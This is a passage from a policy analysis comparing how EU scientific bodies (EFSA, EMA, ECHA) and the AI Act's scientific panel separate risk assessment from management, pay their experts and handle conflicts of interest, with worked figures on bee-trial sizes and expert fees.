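Millstone and van Zwanenberg, the critics of Britain's BSE policy, have also questioned whether assessment can be as free of politics as Article 6 suggests. *Risk assessment policy as regulatory science* (Hartley and Pearce, 2014) summarises the choices that Millstone and other colleagues say assessors must make before they can reach a result. Assessors decide which kinds of harm to consider, what counts as evidence, how much of it they need and how to interpret it. They also decide how to treat uncertainty and how much precaution to apply.

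Reviewers face such choices when they assess a maize modified to tolerate a weedkiller. They might examine only the grain that people eat, or also the effect on wild plants if farmers spray more weedkiller. They might accept a 90-day feeding study in rats or ask for a two-year one. If the study finds a small difference between the groups, they might attribute it to chance or request another study. Two competent panels could review the same dossier honestly and disagree about whether the maize was safe, because they had made these choices differently.

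Millstone and colleagues argue that such differences help to explain trade disputes over modified maize, hormones in beef and a hormone that raises milk production in cows. Governments often presented these disputes as disagreements about the facts. *Risk-assessment policies* reached a similar conclusion after comparing practice in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body. It found that every system had a risk assessment policy, whether or not anyone called it that, so the choice was whether to make that policy openly.

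In December 2000, the same year as its White Paper, the Commission described the difficulty of separating assessment from management in a memo on fishing quotas, which Lafond quotes. In theory, scientists estimate what will happen to a fish stock under each quota, and politicians decide how much risk of collapse to accept. In practice, scientists set a "safe" quantity of fish below which the stock should not fall. The Commission conceded that this "is already a choice" and that decision-makers may not fully understand the criteria behind it. Lafond concluded that a clean line between assessment and management was "somewhat artificial".

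This is a serious criticism of the claim that assessments are neutral, but a weaker argument against having separate assessors. Choosing how long a rat study should last differs from choosing whether to protect a country's beef exports. The first choice requires knowledge of toxicology as well as values, and a scientist can explain the reasons for it to other scientists. Southwood's committee went wrong by letting the second kind of consideration influence its advice without saying so.

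### Fixing the goal first

The usual reply to the critics is that risk managers should make the value choices openly before scientists begin. Codex adopted this principle in 2007. Under its rules, managers consult a broad range of people and then set the risk assessment policy, which assessors apply.

According to Hartley and Pearce, the EU accepted the principle without fully following it. EFSA's own panels write much of the guidance that tells companies which studies to submit and assessors how to judge them, and EFSA publishes it as scientific opinions. The public may comment on drafts, but in a 2012 consultation on modified animals EFSA refused to consider any submission about policy, saying policy was outside its job. Someone who thought the draft ignored an important kind of harm could therefore struggle to find anyone responsible for answering. Hartley and Pearce think the Commission,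 as the risk manager, should take charge of these choices.

Managers set the goal for protecting honeybees, for example. EU ministers decided how much a pesticide may shrink a colony before the loss is unacceptable. Biology can't determine that number, because a colony may survive a modest loss and people can disagree about how much margin it should have. Once ministers have chosen the number, it shapes nearly everything the scientists do.

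Colonies vary in size even without pesticides, so a trial has to compare enough of them to tell a real loss from ordinary variation. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how much colonies vary, is 20% of their average size. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the loss and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. A standard formula then gives the number of colonies needed in each group, treated and untreated, as about 12.4 × (standard deviation ÷ loss)².

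| Largest acceptable loss | Colonies needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 5% | 198 |

Halving the acceptable loss makes the trial four times as large. A company might manage 50 treated colonies on suitable farms but not 198, in which case the assessors would have to rely more on laboratory tests and computer models. The goal also affects what ministers can conclude from a reassuring result. With only 13 colonies in each group, researchers would miss a true 10% loss nearly two times in three, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that there was none.

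The choice of colony size matters as much as the percentage. Because of that choice, scientists count bees, when they might otherwise have measured honey production or how well foragers find their way home. It also doesn't cover bumblebees and solitary bees, which need separate goals.

Setting the goal first makes the political choice visible, but politicians need scientists to explain what each option would involve. Ministers who don't know how much healthy colonies vary may choose a limit that no affordable trial could test. The Red Book warned that a separate organisation could disrupt this kind of two-way communication. Governments must also be willing to choose. Those that abstain from votes on genetically modified crops to avoid blame have the same reason to let EFSA set a politically awkward limit.

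### Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable?

The AI Act has no equivalent of the bee limit. The one number lawmakers chose, the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, helps determine which developers have extra duties. It does not set a limit on the danger that remains after those developers have carried out their duties.

An AI developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its own model, so it is the first to judge whether it has reduced them enough. The same company estimates the risk, decides whether to accept it and earns money from the product. The AI Office can disagree and has powers to enforce its view, but usually after the company has decided. EU food law also gives producers the main responsibility for safety, but for products such as additives and pesticides, the public assessment and the Commission's decision come before the product goes on sale.

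The scientific panel has no power to set an acceptable level of risk, but it may influence one, because its tasks include helping to develop benchmarks and other tests. Suppose the AI Office asks the panel how to test whether a model can break into company networks. The members must decide how well defended the test network should be, how many attempts the model gets and whether a skilled person may help it. They must also decide whether one success in a hundred attempts is alarming. These are all choices of risk assessment policy. If the panel publishes the resulting test as a purely technical standard, it will be open to the same criticism as EFSA's guidance.

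The Commission could make the most political of these choices first. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues point out in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024) that the Commission may adjust the Act's thresholds, benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation to which Parliament and the Council can object. These powers concern which models count as systemically risky, so they would not alone settle how much risk is tolerable, but they show that elected politicians can review a technical number in AI law. A tolerable level of AI risk would be harder to specify than a tolerable loss of bees, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely the next one is.

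The panel's position inside the Commission is also a problem, because its secretariat comes partly from the AI Office, which is the enforcer. This resembles the 1997 arrangement more than EFSA, but the separation is weaker in one respect. The 1997 reform moved the food committees away from the department that looked after farmers. The AI Office belongs to the Commission's digital department, where, as Novelli and colleagues note, one directorate was responsible for both "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry". An official who wants European AI companies to grow may not welcome advice that would burden them.

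An enforcer has an interest in advice that makes a company's model look dangerous if it is pursuing the company, and in less alarming advice if it has decided to leave the company alone. Nothing published shows the AI Office pressing the panel to overstate or understate a risk. But Southwood's committee held back because its members guessed what the ministry would accept, and AI panel members who want a second two-year term may make similar guesses about the Commission even if nobody presses them.

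Closeness also has advantages, since the panel was able to suggest questions for OpenAI and Anthropic while the AI Office was still pursuing them, and a distant agency might have taken months. Novelli and colleagues favour doing some AI work inside the Commission and some in agencies at arm's length from it. The Red Book's reasoning suggests that where the panel sits matters less than whether it writes down its assumptions and lets outside scientists check them. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, which would make such checking possible. But the exceptions for secrecy are most likely to apply to the most capable models, for which the choice of assumptions matters most.

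## Who does the work, and what are the experts paid?

EFSA pays its outside experts by the day, EMA pays the national authorities that employ its assessors, and ECHA relies mainly on member states to lend it people. The AI panel's arrangement is closest to EFSA's, because the Commission recruits its members as individuals and pays them directly. But it pays only the few members who work on a task the AI Office has requested, and nobody earns a fee for a warning that the panel prepares on its own initiative.

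### EFSA's day rate

EFSA has several hundred staff, but its panel members keep their jobs elsewhere. In October 2002 the agency's Management Board set their fee at €300 for each full day of meetings. They received nothing for reading the dossier beforehand or for drafting the opinion afterwards.

Three years later the agency proposed raising the fee from €300 to €450. EFSA's *Scientific Committee and panels* (2005) cites a growing workload, the journeys to and from Parma, and the need to match comparable bodies such as the Commission's research department. EFSA estimated that the increase would cost €830,000 in 2006 and expected to recover almost half of that through cheaper flights. The estimate implies about 5,500 paid meeting days a year. The fee stayed at €300 until 2010 and then rose only to €385.

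By December 2019 EFSA was worried about its supply of experts. It told its board in a note that fewer scientists were applying to join the panels and that partner organisations had less expertise to offer (*Management Board decision concerning the establishment and operations of the Scientific Committee*, 2019). Some experts were using their free time or annual leave to work for EFSA for up to 50 days a year. At €385 a day, 50 days would have come to €19,250.

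The institutes that employed panel members were also unhappy. When EFSA surveyed them in 2016, their main concern was the time that panel work took. The fee covered neither preparation nor travelling time, so the institutes struggled to pay for the work their experts missed while serving on panels. Above all, they wanted EFSA or the EU to pay properly for the experts' time.

According to the same note, EFSA had never formally assessed its experts' performance, because its "core business" (apparently the departments that ran the scientific work) considered the pay "not proportionate to the work performed". The agency feared that appraisals would make the work even less attractive to experts. Low pay had therefore affected quality control as well as recruitment.

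Under the new rates, which began in 2020, members received €450 for a full day's meeting and up to €450 for preparing for it, or up to €900 in all, according to EFSA's *75th Advisory Forum Expert Update* (2020). Commission rules allowed at most €450 for a full working day, so EFSA more than doubled the pay mainly by counting work it had previously ignored. EFSA also began the appraisals in February and March 2020, when it rated its panel members and they rated the support it gave them.

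Around the same time, EFSA asked 174 panel members to stay for three more years, and only eight declined. In its next open call, in 2023, more than four candidates scored above the pass mark for every seat. EFSA no longer seems short of people willing to serve. The higher fee probably helped, but scientists also join for influence and standing. Members who had accepted the old rates were also unlikely to leave just as the pay improved.

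For smaller jobs, such as checking whether a dossier is complete or extracting data from published studies, EFSA hires individual scientific advisers who don't sit on the panels. EFSA (2026) offers them €360 a day, up to €140,000 per person over five years, which allows about 78 days of work a year. The daily fee is lower than a panel member's, but advisers are paid for every day in the contract, including days spent working alone.

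### EMA pays the employer

EMA pays institutions for assessments. Drug companies pay the agency a fee for each one, and under a 2024 regulation on its fees EMA passes part of that money to the national authorities that supply the rapporteur and co-rapporteur. The CHMP member who leads an assessment has a team of salaried colleagues at their national authority, who do much of the detailed work during normal working hours. EMA refunds delegates' travel to meetings under fairly frugal rules, such as €0.30 a kilometre for those who drive because no train serves the route.

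This arrangement solves the problem that EFSA's partner institutes complained about, because an authority that leads many assessments can use the income to hire assessors. It also explains why so few CHMP members come from universities, since a professor has no department of drug assessors to call on. The drawback is that national regulators come to rely on fees from the companies whose products they judge, though an authority earns its share for doing the assessment, whatever the opinion.

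The new EU medicines law will cut the time for each assessment by one-seventh, which will put these teams under more pressure unless the authorities hire more people or the agency finds work to drop. Merging the committees should reduce some duplicated work.

### ECHA borrows its experts

ECHA expects members of RAC, its risk committee, to spend at least half their working time on the committee. Assuming 220 working days a year, that is 110 days, more than twice the free time that EFSA's busiest experts were giving. Members' employers normally keep paying their salaries. Working half-time, the 46 regular members serving in October 2024 would together provide the equivalent of 23 full-time scientists. At EFSA's €450 a day, their time would cost about €2.3 million a year.

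ECHA covers travel and living expenses and pays rapporteurs for some opinions. It does not pay them for opinions on how to classify a chemical's hazards, such as whether the law should treat it as a carcinogen. For these opinions, it instead covers the cost of bringing one adviser to the meeting to support the rapporteur. Advisers from outside the public service can also receive a fee for contributing to the meeting, so an adviser may earn more than the member who wrote the opinion.

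Governments have not lent enough people. In July 2024 the heads of two Commission departments and of ECHA wrote to the member states about a "historically low level" of membership. The country list attached to the letter, the European Commission's *Nomination of members to Committees for Risk Assessment and Socio-economic Analysis* (2024), shows that RAC had 44 regular members and SEAC, the economic committee, had only 30, out of a possible 60 each.

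Only seven countries had filled all four of their places. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Malta had nobody on either committee. Country size explains only some of the gaps, since Poland had no member on SEAC while Cyprus had two. By October RAC had gained two members.

ECHA has had this problem for more than a decade, and its board discussed the committees' capacity in 2013. *Managing the workload of RAC and SEAC* (2014) describes how the agency was preparing for an 18-month surge in applications to keep using restricted chemicals. It was looking for more members and for ways to get existing ones to take on more files. The number of members also understates the difficulty, because some contribute more than others and, according to ECHA (2021), the work behind a single opinion can vary by a factor of ten or more.

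Lawmakers keep adding to the committees' duties. ECHA's *Invitation to transmit names of experts for a pool of experts* (2026), a letter to governments dated 2 July, lists new tasks for RAC and SEAC under six recent laws, on matters from toys to packaging, and two more laws still under negotiation. These tasks need specialists whom the committees often lack. EFSA's position looks easier, since its *Statement of Revenues and Expenditures 2026* (2025) includes a provisional €0.85 million for extra work under a proposed law on plants made with new genetic techniques. Extra money would help ECHA's committees less, because the agency can't appoint a regular member whom no government has nominated.

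The letter announces a partial remedy, a pool of outside experts that should start work in 2027. Governments can nominate experts, and ECHA's secretariat can also find them itself. Pool experts can draft parts of an opinion and join discussions, but they cannot serve as rapporteurs or take part in adopting opinions, so the existing members will remain responsible for every file. ECHA cannot pay pool experts who are public servants of a member state, so many of the people governments are likely to nominate will not receive a fee.

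A larger reform began in 2025 with a proposal for a new founding law for ECHA. According to the Council of the EU's *ECHA Basic Regulation* (2025), the proposal includes changes meant to help RAC and SEAC cope with future workloads. A Council negotiating text would let ECHA's board decide what to pay committee members "or their employers". That wording brings ECHA closer to EMA's model and rightly includes employers. A toxicologist who wants to join RAC still needs a ministry to nominate her and an employer to release her for half her working time, and a personal fee would do little to persuade either.

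### What the AI panel pays

Employers are less of an obstacle for the AI panel, because its members applied on their own behalf and hundreds of people competed for the 60 seats. The applicants did not know what they would earn. The regulation that created the panel provides for "adequate remuneration", but neither it nor the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) gives an amount. Both refer to whatever Commission rules are in force.

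Other EU work gives an idea of the likely fee. The panel's regulation points to the EU's general provisions on paid outside experts, which EFSA also uses to hire its individual advisers at €360 a day. *Contracts*, the European Commission's manual for experts who evaluate and monitor EU-funded projects, gives a rate of €450. EFSA proposed the same figure in 2005, partly to match the Commission's research department, so the Commission may have been paying about the same for twenty years while prices rose.

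Under the European Commission's regulation, only the rapporteur and contributors on a requested task receive a fee. There are normally three of them, so the other 57 members are unpaid. Under the call, all members are still expected to attend meetings systematically, prepare for them and comment on drafts. The Commission refunds their travel as far as its yearly budget allows, and their living expenses where the secretariat thinks it appropriate.

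The AI panel met at least three times in its first six months. Its rules provide no pay for attending. At EFSA's 2020 rates, its 60 members would have received €162,000 in total if they had all attended three full-day meetings and prepared for each.

The Commission offers better terms to the scientists on two other committees it runs. These cover risks outside food, one for consumer products such as cosmetics and one for health and the environment, and each has up to 19 members. Like the AI panel, they belong to no agency, and a Commission department provides their secretariat. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1514* (2024) gives their members an allowance for preparing for meetings, taking part in them and serving as rapporteur.

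Those committees' earlier fees closely followed EFSA's. A European Commission decision (2009) records a rate of €300 a day, and its *Commission Decision of 3 June 2010 amending Decision 2008/721/EC* (2010) gives €385. Rapporteurs earned a further €385 for a simple opinion, €770 for a complex one and €1,155 for a very complex one. Very complex opinions took more than nine months and required very extensive literature searches, so rapporteurs received three days' extra pay for months of leading and drafting.

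### Twenty days' work

To see how much these rules differ, suppose a rapporteur spends 20 days on an opinion, four in full-day meetings and 16 reading, testing and writing.

| Rules | Calculation | Pay for 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA panel, 2010–2019 | 4 × €385 | €1,540 |
| Commission's non-food committees, 2010 rates, very complex opinion | 4 × €385 + €1,155 | €2,695 |
| EFSA panel, from 2020 | 4 × (€450 + €450) | €3,600 |
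| AI panel, task requested by the AI Office, if the Commission pays €360–450 a day | 20 × €360–450 | €7,200–9,000 |
| AI panel, task begun on the panel's own initiative | no fee | €0 |

EFSA's figure excludes any extra pay for acting as rapporteur, a role that its 2019 reform also promised to recognise. The figure would rise to €9,000 if the expert spent ten of the 20 days in meetings, because the amount of preparation EFSA pays for depends on the number of meeting days. The AI panel's figure assumes that the contract covers all 20 days. If it does, a rapporteur working at the AI Office's request could earn much more than one at EFSA. A panel member who spent the same 20 days on a warning that the Office had not requested would be paid nothing.

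Even the higher rate, €450 a day, comes to only €99,000 before tax over a full year of 220 working days, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Panel members also can't make up the difference by consulting for AI companies if the contract could affect their independence. So nobody is likely to join for the money, and the panel will depend on people whose universities or non-profits let them count this work as part of their jobs.

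The lack of a fee is more serious for a qualified alert, the formal warning about a dangerous model. If three members each spent 20 days on the evidence, and the 28 others needed for a majority each spent a day reading it, the panel would do 88 days of unpaid work, worth €39,600 at €450 a day. The AI Office could make the same investigation a paid task by requesting it, but the panel would most need to act on its own when the AI Office did not see a problem or did not want to pursue it.

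The Commission's non-food committees have a comparable duty to alert it to new dangers, which they do through memoranda or position statements. Their members still receive the usual allowance for preparing for and attending meetings the Commission organises. Paying for unrequested work is therefore compatible with how the Commission runs scientific committees. The Commission may have feared that AI panel members would create tasks just to bill for them. A cap on paid days, like the one on EFSA's individual advisers, would address that more precisely than paying nothing.

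It is less clear whether experts are paid for work for national authorities. When the AI Office accepts an authority's request for the panel's help, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. But the clause on pay refers only to tasks requested by the AI Office, and the regulation does not specify whether these include requests the Office passes on from an authority.

The number of applicants shows that unpaid meetings did not put people off, but not how much time members will give in the second year, when the novelty has gone and their own research is late. Zenner credited much of the adoption of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to vice-chairs who "put in countless hours", which is partly why he wanted younger researchers on the panel. But younger researchers are often on short contracts and need publications to get the next one, so they may be the members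 least able to work unpaid.

### A small staff behind the panel

How much work committee members must do themselves depends on their staff support. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect in August. EFSA's workforce is many times larger, partly because EFSA has a wider job and needs its own lawyers, press officers and accountants. The 36 people are also only part of the AI Office's staff.

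Comparing working time is fairer. In 2019 EFSA expected its new rates to cost about €4.8 million a year, enough to pay for some 10,700 expert days at €450 each. The AI evaluation unit's 36 employees work about 7,900 days a year in total, at 220 days each. EFSA was thus budgeting for more days from its part-time outside experts alone than the whole AI unit works.

EFSA's employees check the dossier and organise the material, so panel members can concentrate on scientific judgement. The AI Office's staff are busy with enforcement against companies that have far larger technical teams, so they will have less time to gather evidence when a member of the AI panel has a concern of her own. She could gather it herself, without a fee, or try to persuade the AI Office to make the work an official task.

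## How have the three agencies handled conflicts of interest?

Some of the agencies' outside experts have ties to companies whose products the committees assess. Until about 2012 the agencies largely trusted staff and experts to declare such ties, and did not always act on the declarations. The agencies tightened their rules around the time that two senior figures left for jobs close to industry, the EU's auditors criticised the agencies' procedures, and the European Parliament delayed approving the accounts of two of the agencies. EFSA and its critics still disagree about how much industry money should disqualify a scientist.

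The European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) uses definitions of actual, potential and apparent conflicts of interest from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A toxicologist who owns shares in a sweetener company has an actual conflict if she assesses its sweetener, even if she does so fairly. If she works only on plant diseases, her conflict is potential, because it would become actual if she moved to assessing the sweetener. If she owns no shares but has the same surname as the company's owner, the conflict is apparent, because people may suspect an influence that does not exist.

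### Leaving for industry

In 2008, the head of EFSA's unit on genetically modified organisms joined a biotechnology company less than two months after leaving the agency. A German campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies. In draft recommendations published in December 2011, the Ombudsman found that EFSA had not examined the move thoroughly enough, and wanted the agency to make clear that negotiating such a job while still working there could itself be a conflict of interest.

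Diána Bánáti, a Hungarian scientist, had chaired EFSA's Management Board since 2008. In September 2010 José Bové, deputy chair of the European Parliament's agriculture committee, publicised her links to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food, chemical and pharmaceutical companies finance. She was reportedly a director of its European branch. Bové later said he had warned the responsible commissioner, John Dalli, that July, early enough for the Commission to propose someone else for the board.

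Bánáti remained EFSA's chair for another 20 months. She resigned on 8 May 2012 at the agency's request because she was taking a job at ILSI that was "not compatible" with her role, according to an EFSA statement in New Food's *EFSA Management Board Chair resigns* (2012). Agence Europe's *Diana Banati resigns from board over conflict of interests* (2012) reported that the job was executive and scientific director of ILSI Europe.

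EFSA's board appoints the scientists who write its scientific opinions, and it adopts the rules on which industry ties they may have. The chair does not write opinions, so the case did not involve a biased assessment of an additive or pesticide, but her ties to an industry-funded institute made it harder for EFSA to enforce those rules convincingly.

Thomas Lönngren stepped down as EMA's executive director on 31 December 2010. EU staff rules require former officials to tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. On 10 February 2011 Lönngren told EMA that he had started a consultancy, and listed his activities. He had signed a contract on 17 January to give strategic advice to the management of NDA, a consultancy whose clients included drug companies. He had also joined the board of CBio, an Australian company with no medicines or clinical trials in Europe,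 and was advising a venture capital firm that invested in health care.

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Activities of former EMA Executive Director Thomas Lönngren*, EMA's Management Board decided in March that none of these activities was a conflict of interest, though its members regretted how late he had reported them. EMA's *Decision of the Management Board under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations* (2011) barred Lönngren, for two years after leaving, from managing or advising a pharmaceutical company, giving anyone product advice on matters within EMA's remit, or contacting its staff or committee members in the course of his work.

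The board had to judge the case on the information Lönngren gave it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, three campaign groups wrote to the Commission and EMA that December with evidence that he had set up his firm in November 2010, while he still ran the agency. The board had treated the consultancy as something he did after leaving. If the groups were right, the board should also have asked whether he was preparing to sell advice to the industry while still regulating it.

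### Parliament delays the accounts

Each year the European Parliament decides whether to approve how an agency spent its budget, a step called discharge. On 10 May 2012, two days after Bánáti resigned, Parliament postponed discharge of EFSA's and EMA's 2010 budgets. The vote to postpone EFSA's discharge was close, at 321 to 306 with 14 abstentions. But 481 members supported the resolution criticising the agency, so many who opposed the delay seem to have shared the concerns behind it.

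The criticisms in the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* summary on EFSA include Bánáti's links to ILSI, the departure of the biotechnology official and repeated allegations about members of the panels on food additives and genetically modified organisms. Parliament also made complaints unrelated to industry, including that each meeting of EFSA's 15-member board cost an average of €92,630, almost three times as much as at the next most expensive agency.

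Parliament postponed EMA's discharge by 340 votes to 268. Unlike the agency's board, it considered that letting Lönngren take up his new activities had broken the rules on conflicts of interest. It also objected that EMA relied mainly on trust when checking experts' declarations, and decided to wait for the auditors' findings before approving the accounts, according to the European Parliament's *2010 discharge* summary on EMA.

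Parliament approved both agencies' accounts in October 2012. EFSA's new rules on screening experts had taken effect in July, and the agency had begun checking a random sample of declarations. According to Parliament, experts who broke the rules faced a five-year exclusion. The postponement explains at most part of this change, because EFSA had adopted the underlying policy in December 2011 and published the detailed rules in March 2012. Parliament had been applying pressure since 2010, and the vote to postpone came near the end of that period.

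### What the auditors found

In 2011, Parliament asked the Court of Auditors to examine how agencies dealt with conflicts of interest. The auditors chose EFSA, EMA, ECHA and the EU's aviation safety agency, and concluded that none of the four managed conflicts of interest adequately. EMA and EFSA had the most advanced policies, ECHA's were less complete, and the aviation agency had no policy of its own. The auditors assessed whether the agencies had adequate procedures and followed them, not whether any particular expert was biased. They finished their fieldwork in October 2011, so they did not evaluate rules that took effect later.

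The European Court of Auditors found that ECHA kept staff declarations of interests in sealed envelopes in personnel files and that nobody at the agency had reviewed them. One senior employee had declared renting an apartment to a company with many applications before ECHA, and another had previously worked for a large company whose applications his unit handled. Both had disclosed their interests as the rules required. But ECHA relied on staff to tell their superiors separately if they noticed a conflict, so the written declarations did not help it detect conflicts.

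EMA had the clearest criteria of the four but sometimes misapplied them. It placed two experts who had worked for pharmaceutical companies in its lowest risk category. The criteria also let a scientist who was receiving a grant from a drug company lead the assessment of that company's medicine, and EMA ignored a spouse's shares when it decided what an expert could work on.

EMA also lacked control over who sat on its committees. It found that one committee member had a conflict serious enough to rule out membership, but the member kept attending meetings, and the Commission, which had made the appointment, renewed it for three years. The member's new declaration omitted the interest, which was inconsistent with the published CV. EFSA chooses its own candidates and can reject them, whereas EMA and ECHA depend on nominations or appointments by others. The national quotas that ensure every government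 is represented therefore make it harder to exclude someone with a conflict.

EMA's conflict rules did not cover the assessment teams at national medicines authorities, and the agency did not check whether those authorities had adequate rules of their own. In principle, a company's former consultant could have drafted part of the report on that company's drug without EMA knowing.

The auditors' most awkward example at EFSA involved intellectual rather than financial interests. A scientific body reviewed a concept for EFSA after most of its members had promoted that concept in publications and workshops. The agency saw no conflict. Scientists who have worked on an idea understand it best, but their reputations also depend on it. The auditors thought EFSA's criteria were too vague to deal with such cases consistently. Two EFSA board members had given up posts in an industry-funded organisation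 after media criticism, but six of the agency's experts still had links to it.

Some conflicts came from how the agencies were structured, so declaring them would not remove them. EMA's Management Board consists mainly of representatives of national authorities, and it sets the fees that EMA pays those authorities for their work. It rejected a proposal to base the fees on actual costs.

In its response to the audit, EMA listed several changes that address these findings. It had introduced restrictions for experts whose institutions receive money from a drug company, and for those whose household members have direct interests in one. It had also begun publishing every expert's declaration with the risk level it had assigned, and in April 2012 it adopted a procedure for dealing with experts who conceal an interest. Publication lets journalists and rival companies help check the declarations,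 which was useful because the agency then involved some 3,800 experts.

### From declaration to exclusion

EFSA and EMA first have experts fill in a form about their jobs, shares, consultancy, research funding, patents and seats on scientific bodies. The forms cover current and past activities, generally going back five years, and also ask about close relatives. When the auditors visited, EFSA required a further declaration before each meeting and asked members to mention any unforeseen interest aloud during it.

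The agency then compares the answers with its criteria. EMA uses a matrix that links each kind of interest to a restriction, depending partly on whether the interest is current or past. The auditors cited an expert who had consulted for several drug companies until August 2007. Under EMA's criteria, he should have stayed out of certain work on those companies or their products, but the agency imposed no restriction. In September 2011, ECHA began requiring candidates for its two committees to declare their interests before appointment. But its policy did not define which interests were incompatible with the role, so much depended on the judgement of whoever read the form.

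A minor conflict may restrict an expert's role in only one agenda item. An EFSA panel member might stay as an observer without a vote, or leave the discussion of a single product, and EFSA records the measure in the published minutes. For more serious conflicts, EFSA can refuse to let someone chair or join a panel, or ask the person to give up a post or sell shares.

Under the policy EFSA adopted in June 2017, scientists cannot join a panel until two years after certain ties to industry, including employment, have ended. This cooling-off period is automatic, so officials have less room to make an exception for a candidate they want. WiredGov's *EFSA reinforces independence policy* also reports that, twice a year, staff who did not screen the original declarations of interest re-examine a sample of them, and that outside auditors regularly review the whole procedure.

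Industry research funding is harder to regulate than a job or a consultancy contract, because so many university laboratories receive some. Before the 2017 reform, EFSA took such funding into account only if it exceeded 25% of the research budget the expert managed each year. A scientist with an annual budget of €400,000 could receive €100,000 from food companies without any consequence, and one with €2 million could receive €500,000. A percentage threshold measures how much a laboratory depends on its sponsors, which probably matters most for its survival, but it lets the leaders of the largest laboratories, who are often the most influential scientists, take the largest sums.

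These rules mainly govern who may join a committee, not what members do after they leave. The auditors found that the agencies placed no restrictions on the later jobs of experts or board members, who are not EU staff. EMA could impose two-year limits on Lönngren because he had been an employee. Those limits would not have applied to Bánáti, who was a board member.

### Counting experts with industry ties

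Corporate Europe Observatory has twice tried to measure how common industry ties are on EFSA's panels. In *More than half of experts at the EU food safety authority have conflicts* (2013), it reported that almost 60% of the experts had direct or indirect links to companies that EFSA regulated, based on a count it made with the journalist Stéphane Horel. Most of the conflicts came from research funding and private consultancy.

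Corporate Europe Observatory repeated its 2013 exercise in *Recruitment Errors* (2017) and found conflicts of interest for 46% of 211 experts. It assessed every interest listed in the declarations and CVs that the experts had given EFSA, which it downloaded in December 2015. It did not search for undeclared ties, so either year's count could be too low by the group's own definition of a conflict. The group acknowledged that some of the fall since 2013 might reflect less complete declarations.

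The group considered experts to have a direct conflict if they or their research teams had received money from a regulated company in the previous five years or owned shares in one. Experts had an indirect conflict if they held a position in an organisation that drew more than 20% of its funding from such companies. The group counted a position of responsibility in an industry-sponsored scientific society, but generally not ordinary membership. It left out intellectual conflicts, which it thought a panel should handle by including people with different views.

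It found that 26.5% of the experts had direct conflicts and 30.3% had indirect ones. The total is 46% because 10.9% had both, according to a corrected figure. About 19% of the experts were therefore counted as having a conflict only because of the organisations they belonged to, and without them the total would have been just over a quarter.

EFSA disputed the definition of a conflict of interest more than the underlying facts. In 2013 its board chair, Sue Davies, said the study showed that the definition remained "open to interpretation", according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA denies conflict of interest allegations* (2013). In 2017 the agency called the new figures misleading and accused the campaigners of chasing headlines, according to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts of interest* (2017).

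The biggest difference is that EFSA checks an expert's interests against the work of the particular panel, while the campaigners count ties to any company the agency regulates. The table uses four imaginary candidates for the food additives panel to show how the two approaches differ. The last column applies EFSA's rules in early 2017, as Corporate Europe Observatory described them.

| Candidate's tie | Conflict for the campaigners? | Conflict under EFSA's rules? |
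|---|---|---|
| Advised a sweetener company until 18 months ago | Yes | Yes, the two years have not passed |
| Advised the same company until four years ago | Yes | No, the two years have passed |
| Advised a pesticide company until 18 months ago | Yes | No, pesticides are another panel's subject |
| Receives 15% of her research budget from a sweetener company | Yes | No, the share is below 25% |

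EFSA's narrower test makes sense for the third candidate if the pesticide company has no interest in additives. It makes less sense when a large company sells products that several panels assess, or when an expert joins EFSA's Scientific Committee, whose guidance on methods applies across the agency. The campaigners' test is too broad, because under it an old, small contract in an unrelated field counts as much as current funding from the company under review.

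Some of the campaigners' examples would worry even people who preferred EFSA's definition, because the interests were close to the panels' own subjects. The vice-chair of the pesticides panel was receiving research funding from the pesticide industry's European lobby group. A member of the panel on food contact materials had funding from the plastics industry's lobby group, as he did when the campaigners told EFSA about him in 2013.

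The count also suggests that EFSA paid little attention to industry ties when it renewed its panels in 2015. Just over half the members had served in the previous term. In 2013 the campaigners had found conflicts for 59% of these returning members, the same proportion as for the panels as a whole. If EFSA had tried to replace people with such ties, the proportion among those it kept should have been lower. This comparison is better evidence about the agency's priorities than the 46% figure because the campaigners applied the same definition to those who stayed and those who left, so the result depends less on exactly how they defined a conflict.

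These figures don't measure how often industry ties changed a scientific opinion. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that a conflict of interest was not a sign of dishonesty, and blamed EFSA for choosing the experts. To show an effect, researchers would need to compare how panel members with and without industry ties judged the same products, which is difficult when a panel adopts its opinions jointly.

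### Independence and lost expertise

EFSA's main defence is that it needs people whom industry also wants. It responded to the first count by saying that it could not do its work without leading scientists from universities and research bodies, according to Food Ingredients First's *EFSA Takes “Due Note” of Stakeholder Conflict of Interest Report* (2013). The auditors accepted part of this argument, writing that some conflicts are inevitable in highly specialised fields, where few people have the knowledge and companies compete for them.

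Government policy has made independent specialists scarcer. In 2015 Britain privatised its national food and environment laboratory, which now also works for commercial clients. Other governments have encouraged public institutes to earn money from contracts. A scientist who has never sought industry funding may therefore count as conflicted because her employer's funding has changed.

Parliament nevertheless asked EFSA four years running for a two-year cooling-off period covering all companies whose products it assesses and any organisations those companies fund, and specifically wanted research funding included. The campaigners wanted five years. EFSA's managers rejected the longer period in 2017, arguing that it would worsen the loss of expertise, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2017).

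*We want to get rid of conflict of interests in the EU agencies*, from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, quotes an agency paper's estimate that the loss of suitable scientists would be roughly double what the two-year rule already caused. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting figure. If the two-year rule excludes 5% of suitable scientists, a rule that excludes 10% is probably manageable, but going from 30% to 60% would leave some panels unable to function properly. The group objected that scientists with industry research funding could still join EFSA's panels under the new policy.

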